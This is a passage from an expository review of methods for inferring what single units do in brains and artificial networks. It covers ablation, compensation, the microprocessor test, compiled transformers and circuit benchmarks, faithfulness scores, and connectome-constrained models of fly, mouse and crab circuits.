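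Training also affects how well a network survives the loss of its units. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, could lose about that fraction of their units with little harm, even when the labels were random. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network could withstand these losses simply by keeping copies of the same information in several units, which would make each of those units look unimportant.

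*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, raises the question of what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't. Zhou and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that the total size of a unit's weights was related both to its effect on overall accuracy and to its effect on the worst-affected class. But weight size can't be a basic fact about what a unit does, because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights needn't change what the network computes. It can be a useful guide only if training happens to keep the scales of different units comparable.

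How a unit is removed can also change the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at 0 did less harm than fixing them at their average activation. If a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, setting it to 0 changes its output on only 10% of inputs, while setting it to its average of 1 changes its output on all of them. But if a neuron normally stays close to 10, setting it to 0 could do more harm than setting it to its average, since later layers might never have received a 0 from it during training.

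### Turning units on

Turning a unit on can test claims about its role that turning it off can't. Bau and colleagues did both in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020). They studied a network that generated pictures of buildings and looked for units whose activity matched the places where trees, doors or other objects appeared. Turning off a group of tree units removed trees from the pictures. Turning on door units could add a door to a building, but did little where a door would make no sense, such as in the sky.

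The doors are especially useful evidence because they show that later layers turn the units' activity into a door only when the surroundings are suitable, so it is incomplete to say that "these units draw doors". As Hu and colleagues note, the results also count against the idea that single neurons are always the wrong thing to study, because Bau and colleagues found units that people could interpret and that affected what the network did.

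More recent work has tested larger groups of units in the same way. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a sheet, somewhat like the surface of the brain. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of its face units impaired its recognition of faces. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" pattern made the model identify nearly every stimulus as a face.

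This is good evidence that the rest of the model uses the group's activity as a sign of a face. But like the experiments on rats, it puts the model into a state that normal inputs may never produce. It also doesn't show what any one face-selective unit contributes. The units might be interchangeable, or each might deal with a different aspect of a face, and driving them all together could produce much the same response either way.

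### Neurons in language models

The same problem arises in two 2026 studies of language models. Arora and colleagues identified a group of about 200 neurons for choosing between "have" and "has", using a test that resembles starting with no units and adding some. The test showed that the group was enough, but if another 200 neurons could have done the same job, it would not have revealed them. Wilam used the opposite test, removing a concept's carriers, and found that the model's predictions usually depended on them as a group. Neither result shows what each member of the group contributed.

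Some neurons have roles that are hard to guess from their tuning. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes *entropy neurons*, which adjust how confident a model is in its next token. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

These neurons work through a step just before the final prediction, when a transformer rescales its residual stream to a standard size. The transformer then computes a score for each token from the result. Some directions in the stream hardly affect these scores. An entropy neuron adds to one of these directions. It therefore favours no particular token, but it makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else.

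Take a stream with only two numbers, (5, 0), and suppose the rescaling divides it by its length. The first number decides between "cat" and "dog", and the scores ignore the second. After rescaling, the stream is (1, 0). If the difference between the two scores is 3 times the first number, it is 3, which gives "cat" a probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%

Now an entropy neuron adds 12 to the second number. The stream becomes (5, 12), which has length √(25 + 144) = 13. Rescaling makes the first number 5/13, or about 0.38, so the score difference falls to about 1.15 and the probability of "cat" falls to 76%. "Cat" is still the most likely, but the entropy has risen from 0.28 to 0.79 bits.

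A researcher who removed this neuron and checked only whether the model's top choice was correct would find no effect. But removing it would change the usual training error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The neuron raises this error from 0.05 to 0.27 when "cat" is correct and lowers it from 3.05 to 1.43 when "dog" is correct, so it lowers the average error if "cat" is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Training can therefore favour such a neuron where the model tends to be overconfident.

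We can remove the neuron while keeping the stream's divisor at its original value. If the neuron affects confidence through the rescaling, removing it this way should leave confidence unchanged. This is a better test than listing the texts that most activate the neuron, which might show what those contexts have in common but not what the neuron does in them. Looking at which tokens the neuron directly makes more likely wouldn't show this either, since it pushes in a direction that barely affects the scores.

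### Compensation after removal

Rescaling can also hide the effect of removing a component. Suppose two attention heads (parts of a transformer's attention layer) each add (3, 4) to an otherwise empty stream. The total is (6, 8), which has length 10, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If we remove one head, the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) again. The prediction doesn't change, even though the removed head supplied half of the stream.

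Compensation is less consistent in real models. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that when they removed attention heads, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from one input to another. An ablation's effect on the output is therefore what remains after the rest of the model has responded. Nobody retrains the model between the removal and the test, so this compensation must not require new learning.

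In an animal, compensation can also take days or weeks. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region. If the experimenters instead destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates but later recovers. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that sudden silencing removes the region's own contribution and also disturbs the circuits that receive its signals.

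A simple circuit can behave in this way. Let s be a signal between 0 and 1 that carries the song, and let a neuron combine it with a steady input c = 1 from another region:

output = max(0, s + c − 1)

While c = 1, the output equals s. If an experimenter silences the other region, c becomes 0 and the output becomes max(0, s − 1), which is 0 for every value of s. The song disappears, although the silenced region carried no information about it. If the neuron's threshold later drops from 1 to 0, the output is s again and the song returns. The region's function in the intact circuit was to supply steady input that kept the neuron in a range where it could respond. It would be wrong to conclude that the region stored the song because silencing it stopped the song, or that it never contributed anything because the song recovered.

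Recovery could also mean that another region has learned to do what the missing one did. If the neuron has instead adjusted its threshold, a bird might recover without practising, and the signal s should look the same before and after. If another region has taken over, recordings should show new activity there, and silencing it should now disrupt the song.

Removing more than one part can help separate explanations like these. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to briefly remember which movement to make. During the delay, the activity of neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could apparently preserve the plan and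 restore it on the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown that the recovery depended on the intact side.

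## Tests of the methods on a microprocessor and other known designs

When neuroscientists disagree about what silencing a brain region showed, they can't look up the answer. But for a device that engineers designed, there is a *ground truth*, a known correct account of how it works, so researchers can try a method on the device and check the conclusions. If the method produces a false description of the device, its descriptions of a brain need other support.

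Lazebnik's school mathematics teacher recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik (2002) followed this advice in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, where he imagined biologists studying a radio of about a hundred parts by removing them one at a time. One researcher finds that the radio goes silent without a long extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that other radios play without that object but need a graphite one, and names it the Really Important Component. They argue until someone finds the switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. Each researcher was right, but only about the radios they tested. Someone who tested a fish's Mauthner cell with danger only at the head, or only at the tail, would likewise be right only about that condition.

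Lazebnik also pointed out that a radio can fail because a tunable part is badly adjusted, even though the part looks normal and its connections are intact. He thought the main thing biologists lacked was the engineers' language, whose diagrams give the value of each part and so allow calculation.

### A microprocessor with three behaviours

Lazebnik only imagined his experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar one on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. The photographs didn't show another 1,018 transistors, which do the same job as the pull-up resistor in the switch circuit, so the team had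 to infer them. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They counted a transistor's change from off to on as a spike. Unlike neuroscientists studying brains, they had a noise-free recording of every unit, a nearly complete wiring diagram, and the ability to interfere with any transistor.

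### Transistors that matter to only one game

They disabled the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, so at least one of the figures is slightly wrong.) An average game depended on about 1,755 transistors, 89% of which were common to all three games. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that have nothing to do with any particular game.

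Part of an adder can matter to only one game if the games add different numbers. Suppose a transistor controls the carry from the lower four binary digits of a sum to the upper four, and disabling it fixes this carry at 1. The chip still gets 9 + 8 = 17 right, because that sum needs the carry, but it makes 2 + 3 equal 21, because the carry adds 16. If Donkey Kong adds 2 and 3 while starting up, and the other two games happen to do only sums that need the carry, then only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor does contribute to Donkey Kong, but the label is false because it implies that the transistor does something special for that game, when any other game that added 2 and 3 would fail too.

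The counts also depend on what "disabling" means. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, which isn't the same as taking it out. In a chip of this kind, a NAND gate has two transistors in series between its output and ground, and a pull-up keeps the output at 1 unless both transistors conduct. A NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, has its two transistors side by side, so either can pull the output down to 0. Disabling the transistor for input A has these effects:

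| Gate | A's transistor forced on | A's transistor taken out |
|---|---|---|
| NAND | Output is NOT B | Output is always 1 |
| NOR | Output is always 0 | Output is NOT B |

If input A to a NAND gate stayed at 1 throughout the start-up of all three games, forcing on the transistor it controls would change nothing. An experimenter would count that transistor among the 1,565 that seem not to matter, even though removing it would leave the gate's output stuck.

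### Transistors tuned to brightness

Jonas and Kording measured tuning by counting how often each transistor switched on in the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared in Space Invaders and comparing the count with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some switched on most often before pixels of one particular brightness, and others had more complicated tuning curves. But Jonas and Kording knew the chip well enough to say that none of the five tuned transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness.

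They suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose a transistor in the adder switches on 10 times per 100 steps in one stage and 30 times in the next, whatever is on the screen. If 90% of the pixels in the first stage are dark, 40% in the second are dark, and both stages have the same number of pixels, the average rates are

dark pixels: (0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 30) / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 16

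bright pixels: (0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 30) / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 27

The transistor appears to be tuned to bright pixels, but it is not tuned to brightness within either stage of the game. An experimenter who knows that the game has stages can easily find the mistake by sorting the pixels by stage. Someone recording from a brain may not know what the equivalent stages are, or that there are any.

### Activity across the whole chip

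Single transistors may be the wrong place to look, as defenders of population codes would say. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet assuming that all 64 were independent gave very poor predictions of how often they switched together. An XOR gate shows how this can happen. If its two inputs are independent coin flips, its output is uncorrelated with either one, but the three signals are never all 1, as three independent coin flips would be an eighth of the time. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in real neurons, but in the chip it revealed little about what the transistors were computing.

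Jonas and Kording also averaged the processor's activity over small regions, much as an electrode picks up many neurons at once. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions, but these were by-products of the computation. The averages also had a spread of frequencies that neuroscientists often take as a sign of a special self-organised state, though there is no good reason to attribute such a state to a processor.

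They then applied Granger causality to these averages. This method tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another signal beyond what that signal's own past allows. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results collect. However, in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

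The most successful analysis used all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording described their activity as a mixture of six patterns over time, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. All three signals are important in the processor. But Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable patterns. Without the list of known signals, they would have had patterns they could not interpret, like Brette's reader of hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone. Identifying the clock also reveals little about what the chip does at each tick.

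A program that grouped transistors by their connections came closer to identifying what individual transistors do. In the part of the chip that contains three registers, it found one group that stores digital states, two that mostly invert signals, and one that controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of lines. Jonas and Kording still thought this was far from explaining how the processor works.

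### What a satisfying account looks like

Their standard for understanding the processor is what students of computer architecture learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other modules on and off. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, the decoder activates the arithmetic unit, which adds them and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains an adder built from one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. We know how each module's output depends on its inputs, and we often know several other ways to build it.

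This explanation is much like de Kleer's account, in which a part gets its purpose from the module that contains it. It largely omits individual transistors. One can still work down through the levels to find what a particular transistor does, such as pulling down the output of a NAND gate in the adder's carry circuit. But the rest of the explanation could stay the same if that gate were replaced with a different design.

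The functions of larger parts are easier to identify. In a parable by Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with faulty video, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video, but Brown doubts that she has learned how a computer works, and Jonas and Kording agree. They grant that disabling the console's whole graphics chip might reveal roughly what the chip is for, but regard this as only a first step.

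### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits of their experiment. Their simulator ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, too slow to play a game for any reasonable time, and it had no working joystick. They therefore observed only the start-up of three games, a small part of what the chip can do. They also call their use of the methods naive, although they chose ones that graduate courses teach.

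In slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording considered what would make each method work. For disabling transistors, he mainly suggested testing particular instructions instead of a whole game. This would work very well for the imaginary carry transistor. If an experimenter made the chip do only additions, some answers would be right and every wrong one would be 16 too high, which would nearly reveal the transistor's role. However, the experimenter would first have to suspect that the chip contains an adder. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contained one.

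For tuning, Kording would run many programs and relate each transistor's activity to the instructions rather than the pixels. The six-pattern analysis would need far more data, from far more varied states, and a method that could handle nonlinear relationships. He would look for a hierarchy in the wiring. For the correlations, regional rhythms and Granger causality, he wrote only "No idea!" on his slide.

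So better experiments might well have succeeded, and Benster's suggestion of working up from transistors to gates and adders also supports this. That weakens any claim that the methods of neuroscience can't work. The narrower finding still holds, because a few transistors are enough to show that a unit can have clear tuning, or be necessary for just one behaviour, without having the role this suggests.

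Another objection is that a chip isn't much like a brain. Engineers designed it, it has one physical type of transistor with three terminals, and it doesn't reorganise itself after damage. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. That seems right for the chip as a whole, but single units may be harder to analyse in a chip than in a brain. Every transistor follows the same law, so we can't use the law to distinguish one transistor from its neighbours. A T4 cell's transformation differs from that of the photoreceptors, and we can learn a good deal from it about what the cell is for.

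A more serious difference is that a processor can run any program. Everything that distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the game cartridge, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the transistors. A frog's retina has wiring specialised for the things frogs need to see, so tuning could be a better guide to a neuron's role there than it was to a transistor's role in the 6502. A closer test would use a system whose task is built into its connections, and artificial networks can provide one.

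### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to a transformer's attention and MLP parts. One of their programs works out what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, and an attention head averages the marks:

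| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The residual stream of this model has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average.

The role of a single neuron can be less obvious, even in a compiled model. When a program applies a numerical function, the compiler approximates it with straight segments. In a small example of the same idea, three ReLU neurons can square the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

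x² = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3 this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The program's only instruction is "square x", and no single neuron does that. The second neuron makes the curve steeper after x = 1.

With compiled models, researchers can also build two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two compiled programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule for the pair. The other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the answers. Their outputs matched at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. As with de Kleer's NAND gate, we can't tell from even a complete list of inputs and outputs whether one of these networks contains a part that stands for "the previous token was a".

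Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and no features in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. The model that finds the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 numbers in its residual stream as with 14. But compression changed how a model that sorts numbers worked. The original represented each number's target position by setting one entry in a list to 1, so the third of four positions was (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed model seems to have used a single number instead. It sorted almost perfectly, but the program no longer described exactly how. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not full validation.

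### Training a network to follow a known design

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, got more natural weights without losing the ground truth. They trained new transformers to match the compiled ones even when someone replaces a component's output. Suppose the model is processing "xacx", and we replace the output of the component that should mark each "x" with its output for "aaaa". The final average should fall from 1/2 to 0, and training penalises the model if it doesn't. Training also penalises the model if replacing the output of a component outside the intended circuit changes the answer. Without this second penalty, components that were supposed to do nothing influenced the output.

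The benchmark has 86 small transformers, each with one known circuit. On 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods that search automatically for the connections in a circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best, but a method that uses averaged gradients to estimate the effects of intervening was statistically indistinguishable from it. Simple gradient estimates did poorly. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it clearly beat here. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training had left the models with very small gradients, which may partly explain the ranking.

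In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark and tested two newer methods on 16 held-out cases. One method uses models with known circuits to learn what a circuit's connections tend to look like. The methods reached median AUCs of 0.946 and 0.950 at telling the circuit's connections from the rest. A method can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes, as with Beniaguev and colleagues' predicted spikes. If 100 of a model's 1,100 connections belong to the circuit, a method with an AUC of 0.95 might find 85 of them but also include 100 that don't belong.

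### Scoring a circuit without an answer key

For most models there is no known circuit to compare with, so researchers use a substitute called *faithfulness*. They keep a proposed circuit, replace the signals from everything else, and see how much of the model's behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

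where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative. If m is 4 for the whole model, 1 with every component replaced, and 3.4 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

Models with known circuits also let researchers test this score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on 14 tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. They checked whether the circuit that reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts also got the better faithfulness score. Their main score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Replacing signals with zeros could cause far more errors. In one task, the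 score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

This is Gregory's objection to removing parts of a radio, applied to everything outside the circuit at once. The neuron in the birdsong example needs a steady input, c, to pass on its signal, s. If a proposed circuit includes s but leaves out c, the neuron still works when c is replaced with its average, but replacing c with 0 silences it. Geng and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring selected signals from the intact model, which corrected 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings. Their standard for the "better" circuit also relies on behaviour measured with some signals replaced, so it can't show directly which circuit is closer to the true mechanism.

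Mueller and colleagues also tested ways of finding the part of a model's internal state that represents a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual numbers in the state, which the researchers call neurons. A method that learned directions using the known variable did better than both, so the result doesn't show that single neurons are the best units for finding variables.

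### How much this says about single neurons

Most of these tests do not examine individual neurons. In InterpBench, the parts of a circuit are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A method can get a perfect score on the "x" program by identifying the right block and head and the connections between them, without reporting that the block marks each "x" and the head averages the marks. In Hu and colleagues' terms, such a method has established causal relevance but not a causal role.

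Oikarinen and colleagues point out that most methods for describing individual neurons try to predict a neuron's activation from the network's input, that is, to describe its tuning. Gupta and colleagues mention a benchmark called FIND, in which a tool has to describe an unknown function by trying inputs and observing the outputs. This is a useful test of whether a tool can describe a transformation, but the function has no role to identify because it isn't part of a larger system.

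Researchers are also creating known mechanisms in other ways. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, so a model with many other abilities also contains one mechanism known in advance. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead translates ordinarily trained transformers into programs, though there is no known original program to check the translation against.

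A strict test for single neurons could start from compiled models, because one can trace each neuron back to a line of the program. A method would have to show that the three squaring neurons together square a number, and that the second one makes the curve steeper after 1. Describing the second neuron as one that "responds to numbers greater than 1" would be correct but would miss the squaring.

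## Studies of a unit's place in the whole wiring diagram

Brains and trained networks don't come with a program that explains them, as compiled transformers do, but researchers can sometimes get a complete list of their connections. For a nervous system, this list is called a *connectome*. Anatomists make one by cutting tissue into thousands of very thin sections, photographing each under an electron microscope, and tracing every neuron from one section to the next.

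Even a perfect list of a neuron's connections may not determine what it computes. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron with one excitatory synapse from A and one from B computes OR if its threshold is 1 and AND if its threshold is 2, but the wiring diagram is the same in both cases. The diagram rules out some functions, such as "A and not B", which would need an inhibitory synapse. For a real neuron, anatomy also doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how fast the cell's voltage responds.

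### A fly model with 734 unknowns

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to fill these gaps by training a network model. They modelled 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion pathways, including T4 and T5. The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they pieced together a local wiring diagram and repeated it across 721 columns, giving 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

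In simplified form, the voltage Vᵢ of each model neuron follows

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + b + Σⱼ s α Nⱼᵢ ReLU(Vⱼ)

plus the light input for photoreceptors. Anatomy fixed Nⱼᵢ, the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Data on transmitters and receptors fixed s, which is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The unknowns were the time constant τ, the resting voltage b and the strength α of a single synapse.

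Cells of one type shared τ and b, and all the connections from one type to another shared α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell were therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but the anatomy didn't settle how they compared with five synapses from a Tm3 cell. That left 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 numbers in all. (One very large cell type, CT1, counts as two.)

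The researchers showed the model film clips and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent until a small second network could infer from the model's activity how each part of the image was moving. The second network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not have detected motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models in this way and compared their predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges, that T5 responds to moving dark edges, and that the cells supplying their input are not tuned to direction.

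Training contributed little to the accurate predictions of light preference. Models with random values for the 734 numbers also predicted most of these preferences accurately, though they predicted direction tuning poorly. A cell's light preference depends mainly on how many inhibitory connections lie between it and the photoreceptors. Light lowers the voltage of L1 cells, for example, and L1 cells inhibit Mi1 cells, so light raises the voltage of Mi1. Direction tuning also depends on timing, which the wiring diagram doesn't show.

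The details of the wiring also mattered. The trained models predicted activity badly when they were given only which cell types connect. When they were given the connections between individual cells but not the number of synapses, they could predict that a cell was tuned to direction, but not which direction it preferred.

Lappalainen and colleagues say that their method predicts the role of individual neurons, but they mostly compared its predictions of tuning with experiments. The model may also be wrong about how a cell transforms its inputs. Currents in the model simply add up, so lifting the inhibition from Mi9 can't amplify the excitation as it did in Groschner and colleagues' recordings. The model's T4 cells get their direction tuning mainly from the timing of inhibition from Mi4. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that some voltage recordings also show suppression without amplification.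 Still, a model can apparently predict what a T4 cell responds to while leaving out part of the mechanism that produces the response.

### Fifty models with the same wiring

The 50 models had the same connections and the same task, but training did not give them all the same cells. T4c is the subtype that prefers upward motion in a real fly. The models fell into three groups according to their T4c cells:

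| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct group performed best, but the group with reversed tuning was only 0.4% worse. Its Mi4 and Mi9 cells had swapped their preferences for light and dark, which reversed T4c's preferred direction. Across all the models, those with lower error tended to have more realistic direction tuning (a correlation of 0.60). Task performance is therefore useful evidence, but someone relying on it alone could easily pick the wrong model.

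A single recording can greatly narrow the choice of models. Once Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, the remaining models also had the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. According to Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found more generally that connections alone often leave a network's activity undetermined, but that recording from a few well-chosen neurons can determine it.

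Dhawan tested roles more directly by silencing parts of the 50 models. With the output of T4 and T5 silenced, 40 models passed a motion test on at most two of eight film clips, and the other ten passed on more. So even models with identical wiring differ in how much they depend on T4 and T5. Dhawan also searched for a small set of cell types that could reproduce the tuning of T4 and T5, but found one in only 25 models. Dhawan examined six of these sets more closely, and only two still passed when their responses also had to be roughly the right size.

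The models also failed to reproduce how real T4 and T5 cells respond to a stationary pattern in which brightness rises gradually and then drops sharply. Flies turn when they see this pattern, and they turn much less if experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would signal the same direction as the flies. Three did for one orientation of the pattern and three for its mirror image, but none did for both. Training on real motion may have made the models ignore such patterns, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

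Reproducing an illusion also doesn't show that the wiring was responsible. Flies and people see motion reverse when a moving pattern switches between light and dark at each step. Many of the fly models reproduced this illusion at some speeds, but so did ordinary image networks that Dhawan trained on the same task without any fly anatomy.

A wiring diagram may reveal more when it has a smaller share of the possible connections, because each missing connection fixes a weight at exactly zero. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, retrained the copy on the same task, and compared matching neurons. When the original had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between matching neurons was 0.85. With 80% it was only 0.38, but adding rough estimates of the strengths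 raised it above 0.9.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied the connections of six fly cell types whose tuning nobody had yet measured. From these connections, he predicted that the cells respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees and belong to a circuit for recognising shapes. This is a stronger test than matching old recordings, because nobody could have adjusted the prediction to fit the answer, but it counts as evidence only once someone records from the cells.

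### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick said that neuroscientists could not hope to have the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came fairly close. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the same piece of cortex into nearly 28,000 sections, photographed almost all of them over six months, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

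Computers did most of the tracing, and people had to correct their mistakes. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, studied 148 neurons whose axon traces had been corrected and 4,811 of the neurons they connect to. To compare the neurons' tuning, the team trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any video, then gave it 250 new clips. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a similar model for the same mouse.

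Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected. This could have happened merely because similar neurons lie close together, so Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with neurons that it could have connected to but didn't. These had a dendrite within 5 µm of the axon and no synapse. The true partners were still more similar to the neuron than these neighbours were. (Passing close by is far from enough to make a connection. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon made about one synapse for every 0.9 mm that it ran alongside dendrites.)

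The model also let the researchers separate *what* a neuron responds to from *where* in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run near the dendrites of neurons that were similar in both respects. Among the dendrites within an axon's reach, though, responding to similar features generally predicted a synapse, but having nearby receptive fields did not.

This rule holds on average, but it predicts very little about any one pair of neurons. For example, synapses between similar cells were slightly larger, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

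Weak rules can still add up. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of neuron, and that a neuron connects to 2% of its own kind and 1% of each other kind. Knowing that two cells are connected raises the chance that they are of the same kind from 10% to only

2 / (2 + 9 × 1) ≈ 18%

But someone who knew the kind of each of 100 inputs to a cell would expect about 18 to be of the cell's own kind and about nine to be of each other kind, and could often guess the cell's kind correctly. These numbers are invented, and real tuning doesn't come in ten kinds. Even in this favourable case, someone could work out the cell's tuning from the wiring only if they already knew the tuning of its inputs.

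Ding and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network to classify images. Like the mouse's brain, it developed stronger connections between similar units. Removing these connections harmed its performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. Such connections may also matter in the mouse, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

### The crab's stomach

All these studies treat a cell's properties as unknown but fixed, whereas in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion those properties change. This cluster of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles, and physiologists know its connections well. It produces a fast rhythm, roughly once a second, that filters food and moves it along, and a slower rhythm that works the stomach's teeth. Some of the neurons fire in time with the fast rhythm in some conditions and with the slow rhythm in others, because neuromodulators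 alter the cells' ion channels and the strength of their synapses without adding or removing connections.

A toy neuron shows how this can work. Let F be 1 when the fast input is active and S be 1 when the slow input is active, with both 0 otherwise, and let

output = max(0, aF + bS − 1)

| a | b | When the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Whenever the fast input is active |
| 0.5 | 2 | Whenever the slow input is active |
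| 2 | 2 | Whenever either is active |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Only when both are active |

A modulator that changes a and b moves the neuron from one row to another, but the anatomical wiring diagram is the same for all four rows.

The 10 kΩ resistor had three roles because people wired it into three circuits, although its transformation never changed. The crab neuron takes on a new role when its transformation changes, even though the wiring stays the same. A label such as "slow-rhythm neuron" should therefore come with the chemical conditions in which it holds. Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that their fly model can't account for neuromodulation. Many combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths can also produce the same behaviour, as Prinz and colleagues showed in 2004 by simulating the crab's fast rhythm.

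### Curve detectors read from their weights

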